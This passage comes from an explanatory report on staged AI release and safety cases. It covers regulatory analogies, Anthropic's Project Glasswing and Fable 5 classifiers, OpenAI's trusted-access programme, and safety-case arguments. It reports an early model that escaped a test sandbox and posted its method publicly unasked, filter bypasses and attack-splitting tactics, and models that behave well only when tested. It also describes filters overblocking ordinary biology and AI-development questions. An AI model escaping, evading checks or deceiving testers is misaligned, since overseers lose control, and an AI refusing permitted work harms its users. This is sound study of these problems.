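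The original limits took much longer to meet. Congress postponed them again in 1977 at the carmakers' request and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. According to the EPA's *Milestones in Mobile Source Air Pollution Control and Regulations*, new cars first met the amended standards in 1981, six years after the original deadline for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Over the longer term, the policy looks very successful. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that emissions from cars have fallen 99% since 1970.

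The right to ask for more time also gave the EPA information it badly needed, because a company that asked had to submit its test results. Vinsel explains in the historical study *Establishing the State of the Art* that a settlement with the government had barred carmakers from sharing their research on emission controls since 1969, which left outsiders with little information. Between 1972 and 1975, the agency used its suspension hearings to find out what was technically possible. An escape clause that requires a company to present evidence to a regulator is therefore very different from one the company can invoke by itself.

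The converter also had effects that Congress had not planned for, which shows that mitigations developed in a hurry need testing too. Lead ruins the catalyst, so oil companies had to sell unleaded petrol, and lead in the air fell dramatically. But by June 1975 the White House (1975) was arguing for a further delay, citing evidence that converters produced enough sulfuric acid to threaten public health.

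### Accelerated drug approval

A drug company normally has to show that a medicine helps patients before it can sell it. For a slow disease this can take years, and some patients die waiting. *Expediting treatments in the 21st century* (Domike, Raju and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval in 1992, partly in response to the HIV epidemic, for serious conditions that lacked good treatments. It lets the FDA approve a drug based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour or a change in a blood test, if that sign is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit while it sells the drug, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails.

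In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department checked whether companies were completing the confirmatory trials required after accelerated approval. Its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers 278 approvals from 1992 to 2021. In 104 cases the company had not completed its trials, and in 35 of those at least one trial was past its original deadline. Four were more than five years late, including one that was nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021 the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

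Those figures are less bad than they may look, because the overdue cases make up about 13% of all the approvals and many of the other unfinished trials were not due yet. But companies do have an incentive to delay. A late trial loses a company money before approval, but once the drug is approved, the company earns money from it every day, and the trial's results might take it off the market. Recruitment also gets harder after approval, since a patient who can get the drug from a doctor has less reason to join a study that may assign a different treatment.

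The FDA was also in a weak position. When a drug met all the criteria but the follow-up study wasn't ready, "we couldn't say no", senior official Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay is quoted as saying in RAPS's *FDA and industry support fixes to accelerated approval*. Withdrawing a drug later was so laborious that the agency usually tried to persuade the company to do it voluntarily, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. BioPharma Dive reported that Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, was still on sale four years after its trial had failed.

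Congress gave the FDA more authority at the end of 2022. AIS Health's *New Law Could Make Accelerated Approval Stricter, If FDA Enforces It* lists the main changes. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months. If a trial fails, the agency can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval.

The FDA first used the faster procedure to withdraw approval of Pepaxto, a blood cancer treatment it had approved in February 2021. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, note that the final decision, in February 2024, was only the third withdrawal the agency had carried out itself. FDA staff had proposed the withdrawal seven months earlier, and Citeline's *Oncopeptides' Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited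 Procedures* reports that this was the shortest interval of the three. The process still took more than 60 meetings, according to an FDA official in Citeline's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*. The maker wanted to keep selling the drug while it ran another study. The FDA refused, but acknowledged that the decision might upset patients who had run out of other options.

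There is some evidence that the power to demand an early start is the most important of the three. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of cancer drugs, found that confirmatory trials finished sooner when companies had started them before approval. But companies may start early with the drugs they have most confidence in, so the new rule might not speed up the others as much. New powers also help only if officials are willing to use them. A later review by the HHS inspector general (OIG), *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, found problems with 3 of 24 drugs. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers.

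### The SPICE balloon test

The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) studied whether spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Its researchers planned one outdoor test, in which they would pump water through a hose attached to a balloon one kilometre up. The water was harmless, but critics worried about where the research might lead and whether the prospect of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

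In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten describe how the research council that funded the test put a stage gate in front of it. An independent panel, which Macnaghten chaired, judged the plans against five criteria in June 2011:

- The team had identified the risks, and they were manageable and acceptable.
- The test complied with the relevant regulations.
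- The team had explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
- It had described possible future uses and effects, and had arranged to keep reviewing them.
- It had ways of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

The safety case that a regulator demands from an offshore oil operator mainly covers the first of these. The SPICE team satisfied the panel on the first two, but the panel wanted more work on the other three. The council postponed the test that September, amid protests from campaign groups. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a conflict of interest raised by a patent application from people connected with the project. The laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

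If the gate had covered only physical safety, the balloon would probably have flown. Whether the outcome was good depends on how much the test would have revealed and how much it would have normalized geoengineering. The council could enforce the gate because it controlled the money and the researchers had no competitor to worry about. The gate would not have bound a privately funded group.

### Rules with their own revision built in

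In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen use "planned adaptation" for programmes in which an agency revises its rules when new knowledge appears and also takes steps to produce that knowledge. They surveyed American environmental, health and safety regulation and found few programmes that did both.

It is easy to plan for new evidence without securing the means to obtain it or act on it. NIH promised in 1976 to review its guidelines every year, and new evidence was arriving, but it had no workable procedure for acting on that evidence until 1979. The FDA's scheme was supposed to generate evidence about every drug, but the agency had little power to get it on time or to act quickly on bad news. Congress did better with car emissions, at least on paper. It commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to keep studying what was feasible,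 and made the findings one of the conditions for suspending the standards.

A drawback of planned revision is that every review is an opportunity for lobbying. Carmakers won delays in the 1970s partly because they kept asking, and a company that expects another delay has less reason to spend money on meeting the current deadline. An agency can limit this by deciding in advance what evidence would justify tightening or relaxing a rule. The Asilomar scientists said they would revise their risk ratings upward as well as downward, but the main revisions that followed relaxed the rules. That may have been correct, since the evidence supported it, but it also suited the researchers.

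### Four conditions

The cases differ in how many developers there were, whether anyone could measure the hazard, whether an authority could refuse permission, and how much time people had to learn.

| Case | Few developers? | Measurable hazard? | Authority able to refuse? | Time to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, at first | Poorly at first | Yes, for federally funded work | Yes |
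| Car emissions | Yes | Yes, in grams per mile | Yes, before sale | Yes, about a decade |
| Accelerated approval | No, but each drug needs its own approval | Partly, through long trials | Yes before approval, weakly afterwards | Yes, though companies overran |
| SPICE | Yes, one project | Physical risk yes, wider effects no | Yes, the funder | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Yes, at the frontier | Partly | Limited | Very little |

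Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition of few developers, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. But this helps less than in 1974. When the biologists paused, their methods had no practical application yet, so they gave up experiments and perhaps some prestige. An AI company that pauses gives up revenue and may lose customers to a rival that carries on. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, many people can modify it.

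The risks of AI are hard to measure, which makes it more like genetics in 1974 than cars in 1970. A carmaker and the EPA could disagree about whether a limit was reasonable, but either could run the official test on a car. Assessors can test whether a model can find software flaws, but they have no comparable test for whether it will misbehave. This limits what technology-forcing rules can achieve. Congress's gamble succeeded because catalytic converters already worked in prototypes. Anthropic's own requirements likewise worked for its biological weapons filters, which it could build with known methods, and failed where no method existed.

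The third condition is mostly missing, because the developer's own executives still mainly decide whether to launch a frontier model. The FDA's record with accelerated approval suggests that a government power to refuse, such as Amodei proposes, would matter most before release. The agency found it far easier to get evidence from a company waiting for permission than from one already selling its drug.

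Time is the scarcest of the four. NIH's guidelines were frozen for about 30 months. In that time, METR's time horizon for AI models would grow about 20-fold if it doubled every seven months, as it did earlier, and about 180-fold if it doubled every four, as it has more recently. NIH's rules also started strict, so freezing them mainly slowed scientists down. An AI rule frozen for that long would more likely end up too lax, because it would have been written for much weaker models.

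## How does staged release work, and what has it achieved?

A developer that stages a release has to choose how much access to give at each step. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places the ways of releasing a model on a scale with six levels of access:

- Fully closed: only the developer's staff can use the model.
- Gradual or staged: the developer widens access, or releases stronger versions, over time.
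- Hosted: people use the model through a site that the developer runs.
- Cloud or API: programmers connect their own software to the model, which stays on servers the developer controls.
- Downloadable: anyone can copy the weights.
- Fully open: the developer also publishes the other components, such as the training data and code.

Releasing a model more openly reduces the concentration of power in one company but makes the model more available to people who want to misuse it. In 2026 the developers of the strongest models usually give access first to their own staff, then to vetted partners, and then to the public through a version with filters. Other developers go on to publish the weights.

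The delay between stages can give defenders time. If a model is good at finding software flaws, software companies can use it to repair their products before criminals have anything similar. Each stage also gives the developer evidence from real use, which matters because a few hundred testers won't think of everything that millions of users will try. The developer can also withdraw the model with little disruption while few people depend on it.

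Publishing a model's weights ends its staged release, because the developer can't recall the copies. A leak has the same effect. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked while its maker was still sharing them only with researchers.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or flood social media with automated abuse, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone could download each version, so between releases OpenAI could decide only whether to publish the next one.

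Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse of the smaller versions and studied the model's effects with outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, gives the small amount of misuse found so far as one reason for publishing the two largest versions. That was reasonable but fairly weak evidence, since people may ignore a small model but misuse one twelve times its size.

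The delay also depended on nobody else building an equivalent model. In August 2019 two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. For the last two to three months of the delay, OpenAI was withholding its model while people could already download a copy elsewhere.

The computer scientist David Bau thought at the time that OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was theatre. Bau (2026) points out that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by waiting, and he contrasts the episode with Anthropic's decision seven years later.

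### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and offered $100 million in usage credits, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

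Internal tests had also worried Anthropic. Researchers asked an early version to try to escape from a closed test environment and send a message to a colleague, Sam Bowman. The model emailed him, but it also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked, and vetting users does little to prevent that kind of misbehaviour.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. A week later Anthropic released two versions of a successor model, one for the public and one for its vetted partners.

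| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview, for defensive work |
| June 2 | About 150 more | Mythos Preview, for defensive work |
| June 9 | The public | Fable 5, with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
| June 9 | Existing partners | Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity filters lifted |
| August 21 | Business customers | A tool that scans their own code with Mythos 5 and returns only findings and suggested repairs |

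Anthropic had said that it would release a model this capable once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On June 2, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built such safeguards. On June 9, it announced that its own were robust enough. It had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before, so the work may have finished that week, but this is hard for outsiders to tell because Anthropic both set the condition and judged whether it had met it.

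### How the public version works

Separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5 and the model's answer. If a classifier detects a potentially dangerous request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model (initially Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The classifiers also look for distillation, the practice of collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Distillation can spread a model's abilities even when its weights stay secure.

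Many security requests could come from either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic blocks these requests. It also blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only this band. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the release, the US government issued an order in response to a report that Amazon researchers had got past the filters in a narrower way, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone until July 1. Anthropic considered the bypass minor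 and blocked it with a new classifier. It could suspend and repair the model only because it had not published the weights.

The filters inconvenienced legitimate users. In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any switch to the weaker model. That figure includes justified switches, so it isn't a rate of false refusals, and it's an average, so it doesn't show how unevenly the burden fell. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the filters blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. The classifier Anthropic added in July also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

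In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had therefore been blocking mostly questions that it later decided were safe to answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the blunt early filter on the grounds that waiting for a precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. A crude safeguard is ready sooner, and people who never ask about biology lose nothing by it. But even the improved version blocked professional biologists from work such as virology and drug design.

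Another restriction, which caused more anger, limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, at first without telling the user. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible (Fortune, 2026). Hidden limits are harder for bad actors to work around, but they also leave an honest researcher unable to tell a poor answer from a restricted one.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

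OpenAI began a similar programme two months before Glasswing, but it started by releasing its models to the public with filters, which it relaxed for people who proved their identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the first version, which came out in February alongside a coding model that the company considered its most capable yet at cybersecurity.

By May the programme had three levels. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, which was enough for most work on finding and fixing flaws. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for jobs such as simulating an attack on a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) adds that users of the most permissive models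 must protect their accounts with phishing-resistant logins. This matters because a criminal who steals a vetted user's account also gets that user's access.

OpenAI's approach reaches far more people than Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic had about 50 partners at the time. OpenAI's broader access also lets in more people the company knows little about. An identity check can establish who a user is but reveals much less about what they intend to do, so OpenAI also has to monitor use.

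The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic now sells a filtered model to the public and runs verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. Its scanning tool is a useful intermediate stage because customers never instruct the powerful model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users can receive only a specific output, such as a suggested repair. Limiting output this way works well for defenders who want a standard product, but is less helpful to specialists who need to ask unusual questions.

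### Did defenders use the time?

By May 22, six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, and most partners had found hundreds each. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These figures come from Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), which doesn't give a total for how many of the flaws partners found had been fixed.

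Anthropic has published more about open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. It scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself and by May had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers. Only 75 had been repaired, partly because little time had passed. Software makers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw is made public. But a serious flaw also took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

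The backlog then grew. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2, covering flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and less than 2% of the candidate flaws. Many of the reports were recent, so the first percentage should rise. Even so, the model found flaws much faster than people could check and repair them.

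Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher assessment in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity counted only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, 15 more than in September, along with about 1,650 duplicates. The repair count is probably too low, because Garrity's own tally of officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic had reached 442. But both counts are small compared with the number of candidate flaws.

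Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of those 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because the programme worked, since attackers have less chance to use a flaw that defenders find and repair first.

The complaint about quality is better founded. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but more than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without that review. In October Anthropic also launched a scanner that leaves the checking to maintainers. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Nineteen were not security flaws, and the six he had confirmed were low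 severity. One project proves little about the rest, but volunteers have to spend time checking a report before they can tell that it is false.

In the spring, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. He called this a big problem in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. As a partial solution, its ledger contains a hash for each finding, which is a short code computed from the full description. Changing the description would change the code, so once Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can check that it hasn't rewritten it. Until Anthropic publishes the description, outsiders still can't judge how serious the flaw is.

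Holding the model back for longer would not have solved the shortage of people to handle repairs. Anthropic gave $4 million directly to open-source security organisations, and in August it announced another $35 million in Claude credits. The credits can help projects use the model to write and test repairs, as many partners already do. But somebody still has to decide whether to accept each repair, and in many open-source projects that person is an unpaid volunteer.

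### How long did the head start last?

Glasswing had been running for nine weeks when Fable 5 came out, less than the usual 90 days for repairing a reported flaw. But defenders kept their head start after the public release as long as the filters worked. They would lose it when attackers could get similar abilities from a stolen or jailbroken model, a competitor's model with weaker safeguards, or published weights.

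On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or December 2026 at the earliest. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber a month after Glasswing began, but said it had trained the model mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In the autumn, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Each company's score is based on different tasks, so the comparison is rough at best. It suggests that OpenAI had come close to one of Anthropic's recent models, but doesn't show when OpenAI matched the original Mythos.

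The evidence on open models is also incomplete. Anthropic investigated the bypass that Amazon had reported and found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic used this finding to argue that the bypass had exposed nothing special. The finding also means that downloadable models could already do some of the work the filters were blocking.

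Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. These claims could both be true if weaker models find many of the same individual flaws but fail at long attacks that depend on combining them. In that case, withholding Mythos kept its more advanced abilities from attackers but did less to limit ordinary flaw-finding, because the tools for that were already public.

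### What did waiting cost Anthropic?

In October Amodei answered critics who accused Anthropic of racing to build superintelligence while presenting itself as cautious. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that he said the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety. A Chinese account of the same statement, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), reports that Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February and made one public in June, probably giving up much of a several-month lead.

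That was a real sacrifice, but four months overstates it. Any developer needs some time between training a model and selling it, if only for testing. Anthropic may also have lacked the capacity to serve everyone in April, in which case it gave up less by holding the model back. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision, since Anthropic was already restricting how subscribers used its existing models. The launch of Fable 5 supports this, because Anthropic planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, until it had more capacity.

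The writer Gary Marcus suspects that the warnings were partly marketing. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he complains that Anthropic called the model too dangerous in April, saw its valuation rise, and put it on sale two months later with some guardrails added. But Anthropic had announced that adding guardrails was its condition for release, and the public version does not offer the abilities that caused the alarm. A company can also benefit from a warning that is true. Still, Marcus's suspicion is harder to dismiss because Anthropic itself decided that the guardrails were good enough.

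### Who should choose the early users?

A developer that privately chooses who gets early access gains power over other industries. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the launch partners, while their competitors had to wait. Price is also a barrier. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns of a wider gap between organisations that can get and afford the best defensive tools and those that can't.

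Anthropic can reply that any staged release has to start with somebody, and that its criterion was sensible. It estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small hospital without access still benefits when the supplier of its operating system repairs a flaw. This is a good answer to the charge that the programme neglected the public, but it doesn't address the distortion of competition, because a security company can also use early access to improve the products it sells, an advantage that rivals without access don't have.

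Wider access would reduce the unfairness but make misuse more likely. OpenAI's programme accepts more of that risk. A source told Axios that the programme also put government applicants through the same vetting as commercial ones (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). Treating applicants equally is worthwhile, but OpenAI still writes the criteria and decides who meets them.

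Five years before Glasswing, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. The board's main purpose was to improve the evidence from this stage. Developers may pick users who resemble each other, and early users may keep quiet about problems for fear of losing access. An independent board could choose a wider range of users and protect those who report problems.

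A board would also have to move quickly and keep secrets, which might have been difficult in the weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This was much less of an obstacle by June, because by then the programme was public, organisations were already applying, and Anthropic was consulting the US government about whom to admit next.

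## How does a safety case argue that a system is safe enough?

Before a developer opens a model to more users, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that others can check them. British oil companies had to start writing safety cases for their offshore platforms after a disaster in 1988.

### Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, an explosion on Occidental's Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry. According to the energy secretary's summary of the inquiry's report to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1990), Cullen blamed poor communication and weak management, and thought senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe. After an earlier accident, a court had fined Occidental over its system of permits for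 maintenance work, and failings in that system may have contributed to the disaster. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found individual faults, but had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety as a whole.

Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case for its platform and that a regulator review the case. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* took effect in May 1993. After November 30, 1995, nobody could legally run an installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

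Offshore operators had to show that they had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and had reduced the risks as far as was "reasonably practicable". They could refuse a precaution only if its cost was out of proportion to the risk. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), by the regulator's head of offshore safety, explains that owners of hazardous plants on land only had to provide certain information, while offshore operators had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate.

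The early results were encouraging, though the regulator was assessing its own rules. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) puts the industry's costs at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. Managers said the work had drawn their attention to the most serious risks, and 9 of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. The evaluation also found evidence that risk had fallen substantially, but that evidence came from calculations in a limited number of the operators' own safety cases. Many managers complained about paperwork, and one company had to write separate cases for installations with identical designs.

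### Why not use a checklist?

Before the change, inspectors enforced one set of rigid rules on every platform, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). Such rules might require automatic fire pumps. An inspector can check for them quickly, and every operator knows what to buy. But an opposition politician told Parliament that Piper Alpha's automatic pumps were switched to manual control on the night of the fire. A good safety case would have to explain who may switch the pumps to manual, why that is safe, and what the crew would do if the pumps failed.

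*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) compares safety cases with fixed rules. Fixed rules are public, predictable and usually cheaper to follow, but they go out of date and give developers no reason to do more than the rules require. Safety cases make developers, who know most about their models, responsible for finding adequate precautions. But safety cases can be long, technical and partly secret, and a reviewer who has to rely on judgment may approve a weak one. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for frontier AI, supplemented by fixed rules for well-understood risks. Cullen also expected the offshore industry to need some detailed rules.

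### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim about the outcome. In a sample case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case must also state its context, meaning who can use the model, how they reach it, which safeguards are in place and how long the case is valid. The context matters because the same model might be safe enough for 50 vetted companies but too dangerous for the public.

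In the claims-arguments-evidence notation, a safety case is drawn as a tree. Each claim is a statement that is either true or false. The top claim sits above several smaller claims, and a box between them holds the argument for why the smaller claims are enough to establish the top one. Each smaller claim is broken down in the same way until it can rest directly on evidence, which is a record of something people observed, such as a test result.

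In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue that every step should be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. This requirement often exposes a missing claim. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't help with biological, chemical or computer attacks. The conclusion follows only if the model can't cause serious harm in any other way, so the developer has to add that claim and support it.

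A defeater is a fact that would invalidate a step in the argument. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, for instance because assessors tested an older version of the model. A rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false, for instance because a user obtained an answer that the filters should block. Bloomfield and Rushby want the writers of a safety case to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues add in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that outsiders should also search, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

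Evidence is useful only if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, for a piece of evidence e and a claim c, is

(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)),

where P(e|c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and P(e|¬c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. To take some invented numbers, suppose a model does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. A harmless model would do badly 95% of the time, but a dangerous one might also do badly 60% of the time because the testers asked their questions clumsily. The measure is then about 0.23, which is weak. If the testers first train the model to do its best, so that a dangerous model would do badly only 5% of the time, the measure rises to 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgments to exact numbers here, but the comparison is useful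 either way.

### The main arguments for AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain the main arguments by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be a baby, may be in jail, or may simply not steal. The corresponding arguments for an AI model are that it lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards and other controls hold, or that it can be trusted to behave. (For very advanced systems, they add a fourth, in which people rely on the judgment of a trustworthy AI adviser.)

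An inability argument needs tests that the model fails. Assessors can't safely ask a model to make a weapon, so they design proxy tasks, which are harmless but require abilities the model would need for the dangerous task. They then train the model on worked examples of the proxy tasks. Without this training, a model might fail only because the prompt was poor, and a more advanced model might hide what it can do. If the model still fails, they check for a margin of safety by giving it easier versions. If it fails those too, it is probably far from being able to do the dangerous task.

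This argument stops working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a model able to automate half of all intellectual work would have some of the dangerous abilities on their list. For some risks, the argument already fails for frontier models. Anthropic would not have needed biology filters on Fable 5 if it could have shown that the model could not help someone make a weapon.

The developer then has to show that its safeguards hold. It needs to pay a group of people, called a red team, to attack the system, and it needs evidence that the red team is at least as capable as the attackers it is worried about. The weights also have to be secure, so a developer that publishes them can't use this argument. Once its model has a dangerous ability, that developer might argue that the model also strengthens society's defences, but that claim is much harder to test.

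Showing that a model can be trusted to behave well is harder still, because assessors have to show both that it behaved well in a wide range of tests and that it will continue to do so in situations they did not test. Rare requests may trigger bad behaviour that never appeared in testing, and a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave well only during tests. Buhl and colleagues conclude that this argument may have to rest on an understanding of how the model works internally, which developers did not have in 2024.

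### A worked example

Suppose a developer must show that a public chatbot gives novices no serious help with biological weapons. If the model fails the proxy tests by a wide margin, an inability argument is enough. If it passes some of them, the developer must argue that its safeguards are adequate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) provides a template for this argument that works for several kinds of harm.

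The top claim is that releasing the chatbot adds less than a set amount to the harm expected each year. The context is a model that runs on the developer's servers, is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and is protected by filters, identity checks and account bans. A novice is someone with little experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. The table lists the main supporting claims and possible defeaters for each.

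| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices | Ability tests and expert judgment | It also speeds up the work of trained biologists |
| The test requests resemble those of a real attacker | Expert review | Attackers split their requests into innocent-looking questions |
| The red team is better than novices at getting past the safeguards | Testers' skills, resources and pay for success | An online group shares a method the testers never tried |
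| The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | Reasons to think it isn't deceiving its testers | It recognises the tests |
| The developer can correct a rising risk within a month | Written procedures | An attacker needs less than a month |
| The safeguards stay in place | Written commitments and secure weights | A thief copies the weights |

To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests and the red team tries to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The developer records how long each tester took and adds the time a real attacker would lose to a ban, because it doesn't ban testers' accounts.

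The developer then estimates whether the delay would stop real attackers. In the template, expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here, a is the number of attempts each year, D is the average damage if one succeeds, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers persist. The developer calculates this with and without the chatbot, and the difference is the harm the chatbot adds.

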